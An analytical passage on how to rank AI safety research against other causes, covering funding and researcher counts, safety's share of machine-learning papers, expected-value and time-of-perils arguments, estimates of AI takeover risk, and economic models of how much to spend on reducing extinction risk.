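The 2025 total is nearly fifty times the 2015 figure. The 2026 total is much less certain, because some money appears twice when one funder gives through another, and because several entries are targets. Coefficient Giving's billion is for all catastrophic risks, including biological ones, and Macroscopic's figure also covers animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had not yet published a list of its grants for "AI resilience", a programme that includes AI's effects on young people.

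Money already committed is a firmer guide. Coefficient Giving's public database showed $287 million for 2026 at the last count, but it left out at least $240 million in grants that the organisation had announced elsewhere. Funding was already growing fast before 2026. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024. Manifund puts the 2025 figure for the same categories at $351 million.

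Most of this money comes from very few people. Coefficient Giving, which is still funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, provided over 70% of the 2025 total, so the field would lose most of its philanthropic income if they stopped giving. Moskovitz is also paying for almost half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been involved for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet attracted many others. Newer donors include the German investor Jan Beckers, who committed €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026, and the chip maker NVIDIA, which in October promised computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

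Governments also pay for safety research. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that includes contributions from companies and foundations. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint programme of the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. McAleese's headcount also includes about 75 people at the British institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These examples are only part of what governments do.

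Spending on AI as a whole is far larger. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. That is about 700 times what philanthropists gave to safety. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance, since data centres mostly serve customers and the philanthropic figure leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. A fairer comparison would be between spending on all safety research and spending on all capability research, but many projects count as both.

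### Safety's share of AI papers

Academic publications give a more direct comparison between safety and other AI research. A language model has classified all 55,794 papers accepted at the three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, using their titles and abstracts. It labelled 9 of the 2,701 papers from 2019 (0.3%) as AI safety, and 999 of the 11,979 from 2026 (8.3%). The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences in the year. Both years' figures leave out workshop papers, company reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

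The increase is so large that classification errors are unlikely to explain it all. But the share depends heavily on a broad definition of safety. Of the 2,328 safety papers from all years, 657 were on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers) and 298 on adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to fool a model). Only 34 were on scheming and deception, and 9 on control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned). Interpretability may turn out to be essential for controlling a superintelligence, but people also study it to find ordinary bugs.

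The growth has also come mostly from outside the organisations that first worried about superintelligence. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. By 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text had one. Mainstream researchers have probably come to take the problem seriously, and some have probably given work they would have done anyway a label that now attracts money and attention. A count of titles and abstracts cannot separate these two causes.

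In 2013 Bostrom warned that new money for research on existential risk might go mainly to relatively minor risks that established disciplines could study with familiar methods. He thought more important areas, including machine superintelligence, would require a less convenient change of direction.

### Why the estimates differ

The headcounts have the same problem of definition. A reader of *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese's 2022 count, questioned its figures for several institutes. The reader found five people on the relevant page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but McAleese had already counted one of them elsewhere and another did not seem to work on safety. The 2025 count lists 25 at the centre. The reader had also heard that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, had "well under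 10" safety researchers, and the 2025 count lists 20. Both organisations may have hired people in the meantime, but a looser definition of a safety researcher would also raise the counts.

The 2025 total also includes 20 people at Pause AI, which campaigns to halt AI development. They count as people trying to reduce the danger, but not as researchers. Nearly half of McAleese's 1,100 work on policy, governance or advocacy, so the number doing technical research is much smaller.

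Estimates of how neglected the research is depend most on which company work is counted. AI companies are among the biggest funders of safety research if it includes everything that makes a chatbot better behaved. If it includes only work on misalignment in much more capable systems, McAleese's figures suggest about 90 people do it at the four companies he listed. The philanthropic totals leave out company budgets while the headcount includes company staff, so dividing one by the other does not give the funding per researcher.

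### Absolute and relative growth

By any of these measures, safety research is much less neglected in absolute terms than it was in 2015. It is less clear whether it has grown faster than capability research. The number of safety papers at the three conferences grew 111-fold between 2019 and 2026, while the number of other papers roughly quadrupled. But McAleese estimated that the number of technical safety researchers was growing by 21% a year, and a reader thought the capability workforce was growing by 30% to 40%. If the capability workforce grew by 35% a year and both trends lasted ten years, the number of safety researchers would grow nearly sevenfold, but the number per capability researcher would fall by about two thirds.

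Which kind of growth matters depends on the argument. The argument that an extra researcher would achieve a lot because few people have tried depends on the absolute figures, since the easiest discoveries tend to be made first. That argument was very strong in 2015 and is weaker now, though new kinds of AI system create new problems that nobody has worked on. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) argues that humanity should invest much more in safety because even a small chance of extinction would justify spending large sums. This argument also depends on the absolute amount spent, which has to be compared with what the work is worth.

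Differential technological development is motivated by the worry that protection will arrive too late. Assessing that worry requires comparing safety research with capability research, since a tenfold increase in the first would not be reassuring if the second had grown twentyfold. Headcounts are also becoming a worse basis for this comparison as AI systems take over more of the research. A company could double its safety staff and its safety research could still fall behind if it gave nearly all its computing power to AI agents working on capabilities.

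Neither kind of figure shows how much research would be enough. McAleese compared AI safety with the Human Genome Project (about 3,000 researchers) and the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine (about 2,000), and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. The numbers are rough and came from a ChatGPT search. Both projects also succeeded, and their researchers knew fairly well what success would look like. Nobody yet knows whether making a superintelligence safe is a problem of that size.

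### Research on enhanced people

None of these measurements covers research on the risks of radically enhanced humans. McAleese counted only AI organisations, the conference papers are all about AI, and Manifund's list is of AI safety funders. The closest match is a funding round of $2 million to $4 million for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced in 2026. The fund had not published the results by 1 November, and judging by its title, the round seems to be for making people more capable, not for studying what could go wrong. The growth in AI safety funding is therefore not evidence that anyone is paying more attention to the dangers of enhanced humans.

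## How can this work be ranked against other research?

A funder choosing between AI safety and pandemic research, for example, has to estimate how much is at stake and how much good further research would do, because a shortage of researchers alone does not show that safety research deserves more money. Most arguments for putting AI near the top begin with the stakes.

### The argument from stakes

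The expected benefit of research is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss and by the share of the risk that the research would remove. Suppose that AI has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that a research programme would cut this by one part in a thousand, to 9.99%. The expected benefit is then one ten-thousandth of the loss.

The ranking depends partly on how much a catastrophe would destroy. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he saw a much greater one between the two wars, because killing everyone would also end a civilisation that might have lasted another billion years. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom calculated that the future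 could hold 10¹⁶ lives if Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years and each lives for about a century. On that figure, the research programme in the example would be worth a trillion lives.

Bostrom assumed that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life counts the same whenever someone lives it, even if that person's existence depends on what we do now. Many people reject the last assumption because they think nobody is worse off for never being born. On that view, the loss includes only the people who would die.

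Bostrom calculated that, on his assumptions, reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would be worth at least 100 million lives. He thought there could be 10⁵² lives or more if future minds run mainly on computers. Giving that figure only a 1% chance of being right, he valued a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰) at 10²⁰ lives. This was a slip, and readers who redid the sum in *help me understand this expected value calculation* got 10³⁰, ten billion times as much. A weakness of the argument is that an error this large doesn't change Bostrom's conclusion. Figures of this size put any existential risk ahead of any ordinary problem, but they don't help a funder choose between two existential risks.

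Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, follows from this reasoning. In 2013 he limited it to decisions made "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and said it had exceptions because people have other moral aims.

Even within those limits, following maxipok can mean choosing the worse of two options. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but its authoritarian control would lower the value of all future civilisation by 5%. If humanity's survival without the government is worth 1, refusing the government gives an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and accepting it gives 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Under maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because only the 1% reduction in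 extinction risk counts.

Bostrom defends maxipok by arguing that likely futures may be either very good or very bad, with little in between, because decent civilisations might all converge on something close to the best possible one. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a permanent world dictator could make society anything from dreadful to wonderful and might never care what was morally right. This seems a good answer, and it affects which research looks worthwhile. Under maxipok, work on who controls a superintelligence is valuable only if it prevents a catastrophe, whereas someone who rejects maxipok could value a modestly fairer division of power as much as a small cut in the risk of extinction.

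### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Critics say that Bostrom's calculation with 10⁵² lives has the same fault as the following argument. Suppose a stranger offers to create 10⁵² happy lives in return for your wallet. If you think there is one chance in 10³⁰ that the stranger is telling the truth, the expected benefit is 10²² lives, so handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than giving to any charity. Almost everyone thinks this reasoning is wrong. People can invent such offers without limit, and anyone who acted on expected value alone could be exploited by whoever named the largest number.

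One way to avoid this problem is to put an upper limit on how valuable any future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoilt Earth. Few people would give this up for a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If the limit is not far above the value of that utopia, then beyond some point larger numbers no longer make up for smaller probabilities. We could then refuse the stranger's offer and still have reason to prevent extinction, since extinction would lose nearly everything.

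The other reply is that the probabilities are not tiny for AI. A programme that cuts a 10% risk to 9.99% has one chance in ten thousand of averting a catastrophe, and people buy insurance against less likely events. A single donor's chance of making the difference is far smaller, but so is a single voter's. The reply fails for anyone who puts the risk from AI at one in a billion. To fund the research for the sake of the far future, that person would have to accept reasoning like the stranger's.

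### Does a high risk make prevention worth less?

David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who want more research on existential risk undermine their case when they say, as they usually do, that the risk is high. His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, v, and the same chance of extinction, r. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − r, two with probability (1 − r)², and so on, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. That equals the value of only four centuries if r is 20%, but 999 if r is 0.1%.

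Suppose that research reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and doesn't change the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it. The research is worth the product of these, which is f × v because r cancels out. Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is therefore worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only the value of one more century, because the same risk returns in the next.

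Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to last for ten million centuries. At a constant risk of 20% per century, humanity can expect to last four, which means about four billion lives at the population Bostrom assumes. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* uses the 10¹⁶ passage as the opening example in a series on inflated estimates.

Thorstad then changes the model's assumptions to favour risk reduction, but a high r always keeps the value of that reduction low. If the second century is worth twice the first, the third three times, and so on, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century when r is 20% and fifty centuries when r is 0.2%. If research could cut the risk by a tenth in every century, it would be worth only five-ninths of a century when r is 20%.

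The best answer to this problem is the hypothesis that the risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls this the time of perils. In the table below, the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period, and research cuts this century's risk by a tenth. The figures show how many centuries of human life the research is worth.

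| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares the first column to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and, if they survive, will probably live a long life. That person should go to great lengths to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same odds every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

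Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad finds no detailed account of how wisdom would reduce the risk that much. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues more carefully, using a model in which a society spends more on safety as it grows richer because extra consumption matters less and less to it. Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of the danger, while most people worried about extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which the same people deny.

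In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one body able to manage every other risk. This is the largest gap in the argument when it is used to rank research on superintelligence. Humanity may face the danger of building the first superintelligence only once. The machine could help with later threats if it goes well, but humanity may not survive if it goes badly. However, every new generation of machines might bring the danger back.

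The time of perils can matter even to someone who thinks it unlikely. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the most favourable case in the table should value the research at about 16 centuries, even if it is worth only a tenth of a century otherwise. Other critics dispute the assumption of constant risk. One commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* points out that constant risk makes eventual extinction certain, and that 10²⁰ people should be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* grants a hundredfold discount but argues that the expected number of lives is still enormous. That argument relies on a 0.01% chance that Bostrom's estimate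 of 10⁵² is right, so it brings back the problem of tiny probabilities.

Thorstad's argument is most effective against the claim that preventing extinction is astronomically more important than everything else, but it does not make the work unimportant. Even in his simplest model, research that removed 1% of this century's risk would be worth 1% of a century of human life, or roughly 100 million lives. With a benefit of that size, safety research has to be compared with other good causes on cost-effectiveness.

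### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual tool for making this comparison comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing good that achieve the most. According to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the idea around 2013 while at GiveWell, and Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, turned it into a formula in late 2014. It splits the good that an extra dollar would do into three ratios:

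- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels out "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar. The formula is true by definition, so it is useful only because people may find it easier to estimate the three factors than to estimate the result directly.

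Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish. Suppose the share of a problem solved, S, grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on it, R, so that S = k ln R + c, where k and c are constants. Every doubling of R then solves the same additional share. An extra dollar increases S by about k/R, the slope of this curve, so it achieves a tenth as much in a field that already has ten times as much money.

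Cotton-Barratt explains why a field of research might follow this curve. Imagine ten questions that cost about $1 million each to answer, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and suppose all the answers are equally valuable. Researchers who start with the easy ones spend $10 million on the first ten answers, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each batch does as much good as the one before but costs ten times as much. The pattern holds only if the questions vary widely in difficulty, the hard ones are not usually the most valuable, and no single discovery is worth far more than the rest.

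There is some evidence that research has logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt notes that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has risen in roughly a straight line while spending on finding them has grown exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. But he also cites a count of leading contributors to scientific fields that fitted a logarithm in mature fields and a square root in young ones. With a square root, the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly. The logarithmic model can also fail completely when budgets are very small. Raising the budget for a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because nobody can test and distribute a vaccine for $2 million.

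Annual philanthropic spending on AI safety may reach about 150 times its 2015 level this year. An extra dollar would then buy about 1/150 as much as it did in 2015 if returns are logarithmic, and about 1/12 as much if they follow a square-root curve. These figures are rough because both curves properly apply to total spending to date, not to one year's budget. Researchers also have far more capable systems to experiment on than they had in 2015, which has probably made the problem more tractable. Even so, a 2015 estimate of what a dollar can achieve is probably now off by a factor of ten or more.

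### AI risk against pandemics

The figures in the following comparison are invented, except for the $2 billion, which is close to what philanthropists may give to AI safety in 2026. The comparison includes only catastrophes that would destroy humanity's future, and treats them as equally bad whatever their cause.

| | AI | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe this century | 10% | 1% |
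| Share of that risk removed by doubling the effort | 1% | 5% |
| Resulting fall in risk (percentage points) | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Current annual spending | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| Fall in risk per extra $1 billion (percentage points) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

AI scores five times as high as pandemics. Pandemics are more tractable in this example because doctors and engineers already know many measures that help, such as better masks, ventilation and early detection. If doubling the effort on AI removed only 0.1% of the risk instead of 1%, AI's last figure would drop to 0.005, and pandemics would be twice as good a use of the money. Lowering the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 1% would have the same effect.

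If returns are logarithmic, most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, according to *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, so a tenfold error is easy to make. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident which of two problems is the better choice only when they differ about a hundredfold, and it would call a fivefold difference a close call. Its scores suggest that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but it doesn't believe the differences are that large, partly because a very high score may be a mistake. It still ranks the challenges from advanced AI as the most pressing that humanity faces.

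The result also depends on how people define a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that "combating malaria" will look better than "global health", because malaria is one of the most promising parts of global health. "AI" in the table could likewise mean everything from chatbot errors to extinction, or only the projects a funder finds most promising. An analyst who counts the money spent on the broad problem but only the benefits of solving the narrow one, or the reverse, will get a meaningless answer.

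### Problems with the formula

*Against neglectedness* objects to ranking problems with a formula that includes neglectedness. If nobody has worked on a problem, any spending is an infinite percentage increase, and the formula requires dividing by zero. The terms that cancel out are also arbitrary, since one could equally well multiply and divide by "dragons in Westeros". The paper also argues that the formula assumes diminishing returns by definition, when they are an empirical claim about each field. Finally, the right person may achieve so much more than the average one that matching people to problems matters more than the choice of problem.

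The objection about arbitrary terms is right but not very serious, because the formula was only meant to organise estimates. Somebody connected with 80,000 Hours answered the objection about individuals by saying that its full method allows for personal fit, which can change a score by up to a hundredfold. The objection about diminishing returns is harder to answer. A later version of the framework, by Will MacAskill and two colleagues, replaces neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of existing work on the value of further work. This version can handle fields with constant or increasing returns, but someone still has to find out whether returns in AI safety are diminishing, constant or increasing.

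The three factors also affect one another. Many people improve the behaviour of AI systems for commercial reasons without thinking of it as work on existential risk. 80,000 Hours leaves this indirect effort out of its measure of neglectedness and adjusts for it under tractability, because doubling the deliberate effort will solve less of the problem if companies have already tried the promising ideas. An analyst who adjusts for it under both factors counts the indirect effort twice.

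Some problems yield nothing until they are completely solved. *Against neglectedness* gives safe AI as a possible example, since a machine with almost the right goals might be as deadly as one with the wrong ones. It then makes little sense to ask what percentage of the problem a project has solved. Cotton-Barratt deals with such cases by thinking about the probability of success instead. Suppose that the problem has a hidden difficulty, D. Researchers solve it when their total spending reaches D, and get nothing before that. If they know only that D lies somewhere between x and y, and think it equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, then the chance of success by the time they have spent z is

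ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x).

This is another logarithmic curve. If D could be anywhere from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the range covers about ten doublings, each with a 10% chance of containing the solution. If researchers have spent $8 billion without success, about seven doublings remain, and the next $1 billion has about a 2.4% chance of producing the solution. Money still does some good on average, even though most of it will achieve nothing by itself.

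The model assumes that the problem has a solution somewhere below y. But controlling a superintelligence may be impossible, or so easy that companies will manage it without extra research. Someone who gives 50% odds of success because they cannot decide between these two possibilities should expect less from extra research than someone who gives the same odds because they think the outcome depends on how much research is done. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* considers a similar problem, about whether the future will go very well, and concludes that such doubts only modestly lower the value of working on it.

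The average value of past work is a poor guide to the value of more work. Vaccinating children is one of the most effective things anyone has done for health, but governments and large foundations already pay for most of it, so a new donor may find better opportunities elsewhere. In research, somebody else would often make the same discovery later, in which case funding it now only brings the answer sooner. In medicine, getting an answer five years sooner means five extra years of cures. In AI safety, it could make no difference if the answer would have arrived in time anyway, or nearly all the difference if it would otherwise have come just after someone built a superintelligence.

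### Vinding's case against putting AI first

Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but think altruists have been too quick to put it first. Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who mainly wants to prevent suffering, wrote *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* as a paragraph-by-paragraph response to Lukas Gloor's essay *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016). Gloor argues that a machine smarter than people would probably also be better at preserving itself and its goals, so whoever influenced those goals at the start could affect the future for a very long time. He thought this gave people who hope for a utopia and people who mainly want to prevent suffering the same reason to work on AI.

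Vinding's main complaint is that people confuse two meanings of "intelligence": cognitive ability, which is roughly what an IQ test measures, and the ability to achieve goals in general. If everybody woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, they would still have the same cars, power stations and factories. Many of these machines already run at 15% to 40% of the greatest efficiency that physics allows, so engineers could double their efficiency only once or twice more. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, yet economic growth stayed fairly stable or declined slightly. Vinding concludes that a machine with superb cognitive abilities would not soon be able to achieve whatever goals it had.

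This is a reasonable argument against very fast economic growth, and it adds to the doubts about an intelligence explosion. It is weaker as an argument that AI is not especially dangerous, because a machine could do great harm with existing factories, weapons and computer networks without making any of them more efficient. Vinding also doubted that trial-and-error learning would bring machines much closer to the full range of human abilities. His examples were mostly board games and video games, but AI systems now carry out research tasks that take experts hours or days.

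His point about opportunity cost has held up better. Money and talent that go to AI cannot go to anything else, and Vinding thinks altruists have not looked hard enough at the alternatives, including serious risks that nobody has thought of yet. He wants more research on what to prioritise. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence* also treats the comparison between AI and other causes as an open research topic. Such research needs only a few people and little money, so it would take almost nothing away from AI safety. The case for delaying AI safety work until this research is finished is much weaker, because advanced AI might arrive first.

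*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many people who put the long-term future first regard AI as the leading existential risk of this century. If the main arguments for that risk fail, work on poverty, global health and climate change would rank relatively higher.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Well-known estimates vary widely, partly because they are about different events. Thorstad collects several older ones, and in 2013 Bostrom described 10% to 20% as fairly typical.

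| Source of the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Rees, 2003 | Collapse of civilisation | By 2100 | 50% |
| Oxford conference on catastrophic risk, 2008 (median) | Human extinction | By 2100 | 19% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 1 in 6 |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover, if AI companies fail to act | Within three years | Near 50% |

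The first three figures cover every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. The last two are about AI alone and come from Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI systems on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover in this sense need not mean extinction. The one-year figure is from *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), and the three-year figure is from *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

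Christiano also gives a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If a takeover requires such a system, his two one-year figures together imply that he expects people to keep control about two times out of three if one exists, at least for the first year.

All these numbers are personal judgements, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Most people who give estimates already thought the subject important enough to study, which probably pushes the average up. Bostrom admitted in 2013 that the true figure might be substantially higher or lower, and added that a low estimate needs the same caution. If an analyst calculates a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, the chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake is likely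 to be much larger, and most of the real risk may come from the possibility of such a mistake.

The disagreement does not always affect the ranking. AI ranks above pandemics as long as its chance of causing a catastrophe is above 2% and the other assumptions hold. A funder who accepts either Ord's or Christiano's estimate would therefore choose AI, while a sceptic who put the risk at 1% would choose pandemics.

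A very high estimate for the next few years makes the problem more important, but it can also count against some research, because a project that needs ten years to produce results would finish too late. According to Patel, Christiano thinks that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If he is right about the next three years, an extra dollar might do more good if spent on helping to bring about such a pause than on another experiment.

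## How much would ordinary cost-benefit analysis spend?

A government that puts AI safety first still has to decide how much to spend on it. For road safety or clean air, officials do this by putting a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If people will pay $1,000 each to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them will together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs, and typically use $10 million or more.

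If we value a life at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). Cost-benefit analysis can therefore justify very large sums without counting future generations.

### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones uses Covid-19 to approach a question he at first thought too open-ended for standard economics. Covid carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response, though Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large as the risk from Covid.

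In his model, a typical person divides income y between consumption c and mitigation x, which means anything that lowers the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, V is the value of the rest of the person's life if the disaster doesn't happen, and β discounts V because it comes later. At the best level of spending,

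u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption. The right side is the fall in risk that the same dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. As long as the right side is larger, the person should consume less and spend more on mitigation.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by c × u′(c) turns this into a condition on s, the share of income that goes to mitigation:

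s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

- Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it plausible that this is at least 0.01.
- Risk is the remaining chance of extinction, which he puts at 1%.
- Value of life is in years of consumption. An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so $10 million is about 180 years' worth.

The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. For the United States, 1.8% of GDP is about $500 billion a year.

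This answer is rough because the three factors change as spending rises. Jones also solved a full version of the model, in which the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything and spending can remove at most half of that risk. Each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that remains. If the danger arrives in ten years, the model's best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year until then. This adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, removes two thirds of the removable risk, and leaves a 0.67% chance of extinction.

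| Change to the baseline | Best spending (% of GDP a year) |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8 |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

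More effective spending can lower the best budget, because less money is needed to achieve the same result. Only the last row counts people who are not yet alive, and it includes no more of them than there are people alive today.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, again with no value placed on future generations. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of the runs, zero in 33.1%, and in between in fewer than 2%.

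Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than it costs. In Jones's model this happens roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1,

where ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is what people would pay to get rid of all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In ten years' time, the rest of a typical American's life will be worth about 120 years of today's consumption, so W is 1% × 0.5 × 120 = 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1%, the left side would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero.

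### A problem with the arithmetic

These results fail a simple check. People would be willing to pay 0.6 of a year's GDP to remove all the removable risk, but under the model's plan they would pay 1.58 years' GDP to remove two thirds of it. The plan would cost each American about $134,000 over ten years and lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

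The likely cause is that the model includes the effect of ten years of mitigation but only one year of lost consumption. In the condition for spending nothing, T multiplies the effect of the spending but not its cost. If people pay in all ten years, T cancels out, the left side falls from 3 to 0.3, and the best budget in Jones's baseline is zero. The rough calculation has the same problem. Its 1.8% makes sense as a share of one year's income, which is only 0.18% a year when spread over ten years.

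Counting all ten years of cost has almost the same effect as dividing the value of life by ten, so a risk ten times as high gives roughly the original answers. A 10% risk would justify spending about 15.8% of GDP a year, and a 5% risk about 8.3%. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Very large spending is therefore still justified for anyone who accepts those estimates. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, it is justified only if spending is more effective than Jones assumed. The optimal spending in most of his simulations would also be zero, since none has a risk above 2%.

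### Why Growiec and Prettner's figures are higher

Growiec and Prettner imagine a world where AI has taken over and made consumption grow much faster. They ask what share of consumption a planner acting for all of humanity would give up every year, forever, to guarantee that the AI never destroys humanity. If there were otherwise a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 10% at all the growth and discount rates they tried. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

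For an immediate risk, their calculation comes down to

share given up = 1 − e^(−p × (ln C + g/ρ)),

where p is the chance of extinction, g the growth rate, ρ the discount rate, and C today's consumption as a multiple of the least that people can survive on. Their tables fit a value of 10.76 for ln C. With p at 10% and g/ρ at 10, the exponent is −0.1 × 20.76, or about −2.08, so the planner keeps only 12.5%.

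The most important difference from Jones is that Growiec and Prettner assume the payment always works. Their model has no term for effectiveness, so their figure is the most that anyone should pay for a guarantee, and no guarantee is available. Their planner also stands to lose all future consumption, whereas Jones's typical person loses the rest of one life. That consumption includes the boom that AI brings, which accounts for nearly half of the 20.76. Finally, the planner pays out of consumption that is growing fast. At 30% growth, people who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years.

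Growiec and Prettner's calculation supports the conclusion that a reliable way of preventing extinction would be worth a large part of everything people consume. This is narrower than their claim that current underinvestment in safety is "colossal".

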